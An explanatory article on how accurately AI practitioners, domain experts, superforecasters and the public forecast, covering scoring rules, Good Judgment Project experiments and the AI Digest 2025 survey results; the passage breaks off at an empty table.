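# How accurately people who work with AI forecast it, compared with superforecasters and domain experts

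## Who is being compared and how a forecast is scored

Surveys often ask people who build or use artificial intelligence (AI) how likely some outcome is, and the organisers publish the answer as a percentage. For example, Techopedia, a technology news site, reported that the investment firm Amplify Partners had surveyed AI engineers and found that the average engineer saw around a 40% chance that AI can destroy the world. Knowing a technology may or may not make someone good at estimating probabilities about its future. Researchers can check this only by comparing people's forecasts with what happened, once the outcomes are known.

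An "average" forecast can mean the median or the mean, and the two can differ widely. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how good or bad the long-run effects of AI would be. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports that the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5%, while the mean was 14%. About 9% of respondents put the chance at half or more, and a minority like that can pull the mean well above the median. The term "AI engineer" is also imprecise. When Notion, Amplify and Vercel surveyed people on the engineering side of AI, 23% of respondents described themselves as founders or chief technology officers and only 19% as AI engineers.

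### Knowledge, familiarity and skill

When people call someone well placed to predict AI, they tend to confuse subject knowledge, daily familiarity with the tools, and forecasting skill. Subject knowledge is what a labour economist understands about wages, or a machine-learning researcher about training methods. A programmer who works with a coding assistant all day is familiar with the tool and has a good sense of what it can do this month, but may not know how fast such tools improve or how companies and governments will respond. Forecasting skill is the ability to give probabilities that match what then happens, and it can be judged only from a scored record, not from a CV.

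People who use AI can misjudge its effect on their own work. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that people in its early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by 40 percentage points on average. In METR's 2026 survey on AI use, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup of how much AI had changed the value of their work. METR suspects that they had the earlier measurements in mind. This is indirect evidence about forecasting, because judging one's own speed is different from forecasting a public event.

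Four groups recur in the research, and they sit differently on these scales.

An *AI practitioner* knows AI from daily work or study but has no forecasting training and is not a recognised research authority on the question asked. Most of the 421 people who took a survey about AI progress in 2025, run by the website AI Digest, roughly fit this description. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reports in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* that 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and that 80% of those had five years or less. A few respondents are exceptions because they had serious forecasting records.

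A *domain expert* is someone the organisers chose for their research or professional standing in the subject of the question. Domain experts usually have no forecasting training. The Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing panel of them, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in 2025. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, LEAP has more than 330 members, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry.

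The same panel includes 60 *superforecasters*, generalists with top measured accuracy. The term comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's white paper, most of them qualified through that tournament, and the rest through high accuracy on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Both focused mainly on geopolitics, so a superforecaster's record is evidence of forecasting skill, but not of skill at predicting AI.

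A *public sample* consists of respondents whom nobody chose for either AI knowledge or forecasting ability.

| Group | Knowledge of the subject | Daily familiarity with AI tools | Measured forecasting skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI practitioners | Good on the systems, patchy on their wider effects | High | Usually no record |
| Domain experts | High within their own field | Varies; an economist may use AI little | Usually no record |
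| Superforecasters | General; varies by person | Varies | High, mostly on geopolitics |
| Public sample | Mostly low | Varies | Usually no record |

Writers often call people "non-experts" without saying whether they lack subject knowledge or a forecasting record. In IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an essay from a US think tank, the "nonexperts" who match or beat experts are people without subject knowledge, some of them superb forecasters. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) calls superforecasters "expert forecasters", and *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) also uses the term for top forecasters, not subject specialists. To count as an "AI expert" in the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a respondent needed only graduate coursework in machine learning or one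 year of professional experience. A second-year engineer who has never had a forecast scored would be an expert in that survey and a non-expert in *ForecastBench*'s sense, as would most professors of machine learning.

### Scoring one person

A *resolved question* is one whose outcome is known. The usual measure for yes/no questions is the *Brier score*. If f is the stated probability and o is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), the score on one question is (f − o)². A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

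As Karger and colleagues note, the Brier score is *strictly proper*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they actually believe. Suppose someone believes an event is 70% likely. If they say 70%, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. It worsens to 0.30 if they say 100% to sound decisive, and to 0.25 if they say 50%.

The *logarithmic score* is also proper but penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, averaged over questions. Lower is better, though some platforms flip the sign. Answering 50% throughout gives a score of 0.69. The penalty on a single question has no upper limit, whereas the Brier penalty cannot exceed 1.

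An invented example shows how this affects a ranking. Ida, who knows AI well but is overconfident, and Karl, who knows less but is cautious, forecast the same five questions.

| Question | Outcome | Ida's forecast | Ida's penalty | Karl's forecast | Karl's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 70% | 0.0900 |
| 2 | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 45% | 0.3025 |
| 3 | No | 5% | 0.0025 | 30% | 0.0900 |
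| 4 | No | 5% | 0.0025 | 30% | 0.0900 |
| 5 | No | 95% | 0.9025 | 55% | 0.3025 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.1825** | | **0.1750** |

After four questions, Ida's Brier score is 0.0025, far better than Karl's 0.143. On the fifth, she gives 95% to the wrong answer and finishes behind him, although she leaned the right way on four questions and he did on only three. Karl also has the better logarithmic score, 0.53 to Ida's 0.64, and hers is only slightly better than that of someone who answers 50% every time. If she had been certain every time, her Brier score would have been a tolerable 0.20, but her logarithmic score would have been infinite.

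Ida had some useful knowledge, but she lost the lead to Karl because she was too confident. If she had said 80% and 20% where she said 95% and 5%, she would still have made the same mistake on question 5 but scored 0.16, which is better than Karl's score.

That is a failure of *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 95% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 95% likely come true. Ida was effectively 95% sure of five answers and got four right, or 80%. But five questions are far too few to show that she is poorly calibrated, because a perfectly calibrated person who is 95% sure of each of five unrelated answers will still miss at least one about 23% of the time. Ten misses in fifty such answers would be much stronger evidence, since a calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than once in a thousand tries.

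Accuracy also requires telling likely events from unlikely ones, which a well-calibrated forecaster may fail to do. Two of the five events happened, so someone who answered 40% to every question would have been perfectly calibrated. Their Brier score would have been 0.24, worse than Ida's or Karl's, because they gave every event the same probability.

Forecasters often give a range when they predict a quantity, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue. The test for these ranges is *coverage*, the share of them that contain the true value. A forecaster's 80% intervals should contain it about 80% of the time. If they contain it only half the time, they are too narrow. Very wide ranges nearly always contain the true value, so coverage means little unless we also consider how wide the ranges are.

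A score doesn't mean much on its own because questions differ in difficulty. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the gap between answering 50% throughout and skilled human forecasting at 0.04 Brier points on sports questions and 0.13 on the mostly geopolitical questions on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. A score of 0.20 would therefore be remarkable on the sports questions but poor on the Metaculus ones. Two people's scores can be compared cleanly only if they answered the same questions at about the same time.

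The other useful comparison is with a *simple baseline*, a mechanical forecast such as "no change" or "the trend continues". In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, with superforecasters and domain experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that individual participants failed to beat either of these baselines on the questions that had resolved. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The result still casts some doubt on the common belief that skilled forecasters beat simple models. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review of the studies then available, had given a 95%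 probability to that claim and 99% to the claim that such forecasters beat the public. It found surprisingly few studies on whether they beat experts.

### Scoring a group

Researchers often combine a group's answers into a single *aggregate forecast*, usually the median, and score that. The aggregate tends to do better than the group's typical member because people err in different directions and some of the errors cancel. Under the Brier score, the score of the group's mean forecast exactly equals the members' average score minus the variance of their forecasts around that mean, so the mean's advantage grows as the members disagree more. The median isn't guaranteed to beat the members' average score, but it usually does for the same reason, and it is less sensitive to a few extreme answers.

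Because Ida and Karl are only two people, the median and mean of their forecasts are the same. Their combined forecasts are 82.5%, 70%, 17.5%, 17.5% and 75%, which score 0.149. That is better than either of them scored alone, even though neither has learned anything new. But averaging does not cancel errors that members share. Both leaned towards yes on question 5, which resolved no, so their combined forecast does too. The same would happen with a few hundred engineers who read the same newsletters and have absorbed the same view of where AI is going.

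Comparing one group's median with another group's individuals is misleading, because taking the median can improve accuracy by much more than the groups differ. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual performance, while the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 of a standard deviation.

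Comparisons can also mislead when each group's forecasts are aggregated differently. For example, the often-repeated claim that amateur forecasters beat US intelligence analysts by 30% was traced by IFP to an unpublished study with a 35% difference. The researchers had weighted the amateurs' forecasts by past accuracy and the analysts' by their current confidence. A like-for-like comparison reduced the advantage to 10%, which was not statistically significant. In the same study, according to technicalities and colleagues, the forecaster average did notably worse than the intelligence community. Good Judgment, the company that works with superforecasters, says it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

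Karger and colleagues gave 200 questions on general topics to 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, then compared the two groups' median forecasts. The superforecasters' median was more accurate overall, scoring 0.096 against the public's 0.121, though the public's median was closer on 22% of the questions. This is a fair comparison of two crowds, but they worked under different conditions. Each public median drew on about 49 answers and each superforecaster median on about eight, and the superforecasters had several days and could read one another's reasoning. These figures don't show how a single superforecaster would compare with a single member of the public.

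### Many respondents, few outcomes

A large survey provides a lot of evidence about what its respondents think, but not necessarily about whether they are right. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts combined 1,714 answers about when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, which roughly means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The group fitted a probability curve to each answer and averaged the curves, which gave a 50% chance by 2047. More respondents would make that average more precise, but the forecast can be checked against only one outcome, since such machines will first arrive on one date or never. If the respondents share a mistaken assumption, surveying ten times as many of them would not correct it.

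The engineers' 40% has the same limitation. Its Brier penalty would be 0.36 if the event happened and 0.16 if it did not, but one result is not enough to tell good judgement from luck. Evidence about a group's accuracy grows with the number of resolved questions. The XPT had 169 participants and 172 questions, but 38 of the questions had resolved when the institute assessed them, so its evidence on accuracy comes from those 38 outcomes.

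Even that kind of count can overstate the evidence, because outcomes are often correlated. Karger and colleagues' 200 questions yielded 498 scored forecasts, partly because they scored the same question at 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, and a share price that has risen sharply by day 7 will often still be high on day 30. AI questions are especially prone to this. Five questions in the AI Digest survey asked respondents to forecast scores on different benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI systems. Epoch AI observes that scores on these benchmarks are quite correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of capability. If every pair of results had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), the average of all five would carry about as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or 1.2, independent results. A respondent could then appear accurate on all five questions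 largely because they correctly guessed that AI would progress quickly that year.

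## Experiments on training, subject knowledge and accuracy outside AI

Politics has supplied far more scored forecasts than AI has, so most of what researchers know about forecasting skill comes from questions about wars, elections and sanctions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the best-known early work in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Starting in 1988, he asked political professionals to estimate the probabilities of events up to five years ahead, such as a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev or a peaceful end to apartheid. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), which Tetlock co-wrote, reports that these experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models, or even chance. A Good Authority article by members of the same research group, *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, reports that this was true even in the experts'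 own fields.

After rereading Tetlock's book, technicalities and colleagues found that his "dilettantes" were people with doctorates forecasting outside their exact specialty, though people often retell the result as laypeople matching the experts. Undergraduates did far worse than the experts. General knowledge of politics therefore seems to have improved accuracy a lot, and further specialisation very little, although undergraduates differ from professionals in more than knowledge.

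Tetlock also found that eclectic thinkers, whom he called "foxes", were less overconfident than "hedgehogs", who explain as much as they can with one big theory. Later support for this is weaker. In the 2015 paper, people's descriptions of themselves as foxes or hedgehogs were not significantly related to their accuracy, and their scores on a test of open-mindedness were only slightly related to it.

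### What an hour of training did

Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues then entered a forecasting tournament as the Good Judgment Project. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran the tournament from 2011 to 2015 and chose the questions. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities. The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs. It required a bachelor's degree, and almost two thirds of its volunteers had some postgraduate training, so they were not representative of the public. Their education was probably similar to that of people who answer surveys of AI engineers.

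*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that the researchers ran inside the tournament. In the first year they randomly assigned volunteers to probability training, training in thinking through scenarios, or no training. They also randomly assigned them to work alone, work alone but see the crowd's forecasts, or work in a team. Because they assigned the training at random, the researchers could rule out the possibility that keener people had signed up for it.

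Probability training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to start from a *comparison class*, a set of similar past cases, and ask how often the event had happened in them. They also learned to average several estimates, use statistical models where these existed, and watch for overconfidence and the habit of noticing only evidence that fit their views.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, illustrate the comparison class with the claim, made before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. By their count, 26 of 194 countries (about 13%) had such weapons at the time, including three of the 18 in the Middle East (17%). Evidence about Iraq could justify a much higher figure, but a forecaster who starts from 17% has to explain what moves them close to certainty. Chang and colleagues found no record that the analysts had considered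 a base rate.

The project's papers use the original version of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for every possible answer and so runs from 0 to 2. On yes/no questions it is exactly double the version defined earlier, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. Chang and colleagues give these averages for people who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions in the year:

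| Year | No training | Probability training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The gain is small but reliable, and worthwhile for less than an hour's work. On yes/no questions, it is the difference between always putting about 54% on the right answer, which would score 0.42, and always putting 56% on it, which would score 0.38. Mellers and colleagues also found the effect in the full sample, which included people who answered few questions. Leaving them out could have skewed the comparison, since trained volunteers attempted fewer questions in the first year.

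It is harder to tell which part of the training helped. In the fourth year, the researchers asked trained forecasters to tick the principles they had used in their forecasts. Forecasts for which they ticked comparison classes were more accurate than the rest, while ticking the political principles, such as considering the main power players and the rules of institutions, made no detectable difference. However, the researchers did not assign the principles at random, so careful forecasters may simply have ticked comparison classes more often.

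Taking part in an earlier year of the tournament did not significantly improve accuracy either. In most years, people who updated their forecasts more often tended to score better, so sustained attention to each question may have been what mattered. Years of making casual predictions about AI may therefore do little to improve an engineer's accuracy.

### Knowledge, intelligence and luck

The 2015 paper followed 743 people who forecast in both of the first two years, over 199 questions. On average they scored 0.30, compared with 0.53 for someone who gave every possible answer the same probability. Mellers and colleagues then checked which traits and conditions went with accuracy:

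| Trait or condition | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Probability training | 0.17 |
| Open-mindedness | 0.10 |

Subject knowledge helped about as much as intelligence, but a correlation of 0.22 means that it accounted for only about 5% of the differences in accuracy. Its true contribution could be larger, because the researchers measured knowledge only roughly, with true-or-false quizzes on current affairs. Most of the volunteers also knew a good deal about politics already, and a narrow range of knowledge tends to shrink the correlation. We can infer little from the figure about how they would compare with people who never follow the news.

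Mellers and colleagues tested whether the best scores in political forecasting were mostly luck, as sceptics had argued. They picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions closed, when the average person had answered about 15. Over the remaining questions, the two groups' scores stayed more than half a standard deviation apart. Some of the gap may come from the experiment itself, since people who had been trained or put on a team were more likely to be among the best. Even so, a modest number of resolved questions was enough to identify people who would keep doing well.

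### How the superforecasters earned the name

At the end of the first year the project took the top 2% of its forecasters, 60 people, and put them in five elite teams of twelve. These were the first superforecasters. The project chose them entirely on their scores. The second year's average scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month, again on the 0 to 2 scale, were:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
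|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week a question was open as untrained people working alone were in the last week. Training closed only a small part of the accuracy gap between the two groups.

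People who finish in the top 2% have usually had some luck, so they would normally drop back towards the average the next year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that superforecasters instead kept up their accuracy two years in a row, over hundreds of questions. But the project changed their working conditions when it selected them, and good teammates may have made up for whatever luck they lost. The paper calls superforecasters "partly discovered and partly created".

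Superforecasters also worked much harder. Mellers and colleagues counted an average of 7.8 forecasts per question from each superforecaster, compared with 1.6 from each member of an ordinary team. The scores averaged accuracy over all the days a question was open, so people who kept up with the news and revised their forecasts had an advantage. A survey respondent who gives one probability and never revises it would probably do worse than a superforecaster with equally good judgement.

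Good forecasters were still overconfident at the extremes. When participants gave an answer a 100% probability, they were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the time a question was open, and about 90% in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attributed this to people failing to update.

### Did they beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

In November 2013 David Ignatius of the *Washington Post* reported that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to secret data. Journalists and forecasters have repeated the figure since, often as proof that gifted amateurs beat experts. The only known data behind it come from the unpublished study by Seth Goldstein of IARPA and colleagues. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, gives the exact result as a 34.7% advantage on 139 questions, which ran from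 autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when Ignatius wrote, and the company does not know what he had seen.

The study compared the combined forecasts of a pool of amateurs, which included both ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, with prices in the analysts' internal *prediction market*. It did not compare superforecasters directly with analysts. An algorithm combined the amateurs' forecasts by giving more weight to people with better records and then pushing the result towards 0% or 100%. This last step often helps because each member of a crowd holds only some of the available evidence, so their average tends to be too cautious. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability. Markets with few traders tend to do worse than well-combined polls.

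According to technicalities and colleagues, the volunteers did about as well as the analysts when they also used a prediction market. Much of the 34.7% difference therefore probably came from how the project combined its forecasts. The project's researchers had also picked the winning algorithm after seeing the results, although they replied that several of their other methods came within 2% of it.

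Good Judgment has argued indirectly that the superforecasters might also have beaten the analysts. Its argument is that the algorithm beat the analysts one year, and the next year the accuracy of the superforecasters' own prediction market was not significantly different from the algorithm's. But the two years used different questions, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the market and the algorithm were equally accurate.

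It also isn't clear that the analysts were forecasting as experts. Christian Ruhl, replying to technicalities and colleagues, pointed out that analysts specialise, while the tournament's questions covered many subjects, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been guessing the price of the rouble. Some analysts may have treated the market as a game or a break from their normal work.

The evidence on intelligence analysts is mixed. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) collected 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and could convert the wording of 2,013 into probabilities. These forecasts were very well calibrated and distinguished likely from unlikely events well, though they were underconfident. But Mellers and colleagues cite an experiment by Reyna and colleagues in which intelligence analysts were more prone than students to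 *framing effects*, in which people answer logically equivalent questions differently because of their wording. Analysts can apparently forecast well in their reports and still be easily swayed by the wording of an unfamiliar problem.

A fair test would give the same questions to a crowd of skilled forecasters and a crowd of domain experts, and combine each crowd's answers in the same way. Technicalities and colleagues found only one such study, an unpublished extension of work by Sell and colleagues, in which the forecasters did about 3% better. In the best study they reviewed, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. The famous 30% figure is therefore no evidence that superforecasters beat experts, nor does it show that experts are better.

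### Experts and laypeople on the same questions

The evidence is better on how experts compare with people who have neither expertise nor a forecasting record. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts, as well as students and online workers, to forecast how 15 different incentives and messages would affect people's effort at a dull typing task. The experts' forecasts were closer to the actual results, but they ranked the 15 treatments no more accurately than the other groups did. Most people could tell which treatments would work better, and the experts' advantage was in estimating how much difference the treatments would make.

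Experts with more citations or higher academic rank were no more accurate than the others, and accuracy was also unrelated to field or experience with that kind of experiment. The average of the experts' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts, so asking more experts was much safer than looking for the most eminent ones.

Expertise helped more clearly in the early months of COVID-19. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 laypeople in April 2020. Everyone made four numerical predictions about the pandemic's impact by the end of the year and gave ranges that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The experts were more accurate and better calibrated than the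 laypeople, even those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

The experts still did badly. On average, only 1.8 of each expert's four ranges contained the true value, compared with the three expected if the ranges had been well calibrated. The experts also substantially underestimated how bad the pandemic would be. All four answers depended on the course of one pandemic in one year, so the study provides much less evidence than the number of respondents suggests.

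Social scientists had less success predicting social change, as Igor Grossmann and colleagues report in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023). In the first of two tournaments, 86 teams were given historical data and made monthly forecasts for a year on subjects such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. On average, the scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the aggregate forecast of 802 members of the public. This is a poor result for people working in their own discipline, though it doesn't mean that a typical member of the public matched a typical scientist, because the public's forecast was an aggregate.

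Scientists were more accurate if they had studied the subject they were forecasting, and also if they used simpler models and relied on past data. Together with the other two studies, this suggests that expertise helps most when it closely matches the question and when the forecaster has to judge the size of an effect. General professional standing in the area seems to help little, and experts who add elaborate theories to the data can lose their advantage.

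### Superforecasters and the public on ForecastBench

The more recent *ForecastBench*, by Karger and colleagues, compares superforecasters with the public but has no group of domain experts. The superforecasters' median scored 0.096 and the public's 0.121 on the 0 to 1 scale. Each superforecaster median was based on about eight answers, with only three for some questions, and each public median was based on 49. The larger crowd should have helped the public, but its members had one hour to answer 20 questions and explain their reasoning. The superforecasters had nine days, and spent roughly the second half of that time discussing the questions with one another.

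The superforecasters did better than the public on both types of question. On questions that Karger and colleagues generated from regularly updated data, such as share prices or the number of protests in a country, they scored 0.118 to the public's 0.153 (lower is better). On questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, they scored 0.074 to the public's 0.089. When a question from these sites had not yet resolved, the researchers scored each forecast by its distance from the site's latest crowd forecast, so part of this smaller lead reflects only that superforecasters agree more with other forecasters than the public does.

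The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) that the accuracy of several AI systems is now statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters' median. The best model in the original test scored 0.122, about level with the public. Earlier in the year, Good Judgment had objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the superforecasters' scores come from a single exercise in 2024 and that AI systems now answer different questions. The institute also warns that the comparison grows less reliable with time.

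### How far this applies to AI questions

Training in base rates would probably help AI practitioners too. Like the project's volunteers, they are educated people without forecasting practice, and the only part of the training specific to politics made no detectable difference. Superforecasters' larger advantage is less certain to carry over to AI, because they showed it on questions with features that many AI questions lack.

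The clearest difference is the time horizon. In the tournament's first two years, questions stayed open for about 100 days on average, and none for longer than 418. As the table of second-year scores shows, everyone was much more accurate in a question's last week than in its first. ForecastBench collects forecasts up to ten years ahead, but its human scores cover only the first 180 days. A question about an AI benchmark at the end of the year is close to what these studies tested, but none of them shows how well anyone can forecast AI ten or thirty years ahead.

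Tournament forecasters also learned their scores every time a question closed. Mellers and colleagues compare them with weather forecasters, bridge players and racetrack bettors, who all get clear, repeated results and whom earlier researchers had found to be well calibrated. An AI engineer quickly learns whether the code runs, but rarely learns whether events they called 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Someone who predicts how AI will affect the job market in 2035 will wait years for a single result.

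Base rates are available for some AI questions, such as those about benchmark scores and company revenues, which have a history that a forecaster can extend. An outcome such as AI destroying the world has no past cases, so the forecast depends heavily on whether one compares AI with earlier technologies, new weapons or the arrival of a more capable species. Even a good base rate can fail on a single question. In 2011 the project asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian before the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for such events, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved yes. On a scale where 2 is the worst possible score, trained teams scored 1.44 and untrained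 people working alone scored 1.31.

Subject knowledge may also matter more in AI than it did in politics. Predicting when a new capability will appear may require understanding how developers train these systems, which is harder to pick up from the news than the state of a peace negotiation. Technicalities and colleagues suggested looking beyond generalists to machine-learning professionals who are excited about forecasting, though they were only 40% confident in this advice. They gave a one-in-three chance that expertise, basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly would be enough to match the best forecasters. They would still select these professionals by their forecasting scores.

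## Surveys of people who work with AI

Most surveys of AI practitioners cover events that are decades away, so they can't show whether the respondents forecast well. The main exception is AI Digest's survey for 2025, which had eleven questions about where AI would stand at the end of that year, ten of which now have answers.

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland ran the survey reported in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. They promoted it on Twitter, through a mailing list and among people they knew. After filtering the data, they had 421 respondents, who could skip any question. According to Epoch AI, about 58% had up to five years' experience in AI, 15% had more, and 27% had none.

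These respondents were not typical of engineers who use AI at work. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (machines that outperform human workers at every task) by 2030, and three quarters put the chance of extremely bad consequences above 10%. They also followed AI closely enough to find the survey and volunteer for it, so they may have been better informed about recent progress than most practitioners.

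### Benchmark scores

In five questions, respondents forecast the best score that any AI system would reach on a benchmark by the end of 2025. Four of the benchmarks are scored as a percentage of tasks solved. On the fifth, RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the AI system's starting code and 1 is the performance of an expert's reference solution, so scores above 1 are possible.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
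|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Problems in real software projects | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple office and computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median respondent correctly expected large gains on all five benchmarks. A forecast of "no change" would have been far less accurate on each. The median forecast was almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and nearly 13 points too low on OSWorld. The largest error was on Cybench, where the median respondent expected a gain of 27 points and the actual gain was 47.

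A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, which gives some idea of what went wrong on Cybench. Many thought that AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking benchmark because the scores would attract scrutiny. An insider might make this argument, but it led people away from the right answer. Others said the tasks were hard but didn't look at how quickly scores had been rising. The organisers had also given respondents an outdated best score of 35% as a starting point, unaware that a US government institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 model at 45%.

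The FrontierMath forecast of 40% was nearly perfect only because it combined answers given before and after OpenAI announced a new model, o3. The announcement came in late December 2024, while the survey was still open, and included a score that the organisers put at about 24%. Binksmith and colleagues note that this score had already passed the median forecast of everyone who answered before the announcement, a year ahead of the deadline. Epoch AI puts that earlier median about 30 points below the final result and the median of later answers about 10 points above it, so the two were roughly 10% and 50%.

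Small gaps between forecasts and results don't mean much here. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period. On FrontierMath, respondents saw a score from OpenAI's own tests, but the result came from Epoch AI's tests, which tend to give lower scores. Epoch AI's best score for o3 was 18.7%.

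### Risk levels, revenue and public concern

Four questions concerned OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, under which the company rated how dangerous its models could be without safeguards. Respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would report a higher level in each area of risk by the end of 2025.

| Area | Rise in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
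| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None; OpenAI dropped the category |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

On the three questions with an outcome, the median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the score for answering 50% each time. But one of the three outcomes is doubtful. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to end without a valid answer, because OpenAI had replaced its framework the month before. Epoch AI later listed the outcome as "yes" because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the original standard. Without that question, the score improves to 0.14. There are so few questions that whether the respondents did well or badly depends on how this one is resolved.

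The respondents' worst error was on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

Some of this error came from the survey. The organisers gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The $16 billion forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the starting figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would give about $22 billion. The outdated figure could therefore account for around 40% of the shortfall. The rest is forecasting error, since revenue grew about 4.8-fold in the year. Some respondents may also have thought the question was about total revenue for 2025, which would have been lower. Epoch AI doubts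 that this mattered much, because only two of the 33 written explanations clearly made that mistake.

The last question used a monthly Gallup poll that asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. Under 0.5% had been naming computers or technology. The median respondent expected 2% by the end of 2025, and the result was about 0.6%. A forecast of no change would have been much more accurate here, with an error of about 0.2 percentage points instead of 1.4.

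Respondents predicted what AI systems would do more accurately than how the rest of the world would respond. Epoch AI offers a plausible reason: benchmarks give forecasters better data to extrapolate. However, only two numerical questions were about the wider world, too few to conclude that practitioners generally show this pattern. Respondents expected too little revenue and too much public concern, so they don't seem to have overrated or underrated AI's importance across the board.

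### Were the respondents' ranges wide enough?

On the seven numerical questions, respondents could add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. These ranges are the best available evidence on whether individual practitioners know how uncertain they should be. Epoch AI published the number of valid ranges and the percentage that contained the result. The counts in the last column are calculated from those figures.

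| Question | Valid ranges | Share containing the result | Number containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
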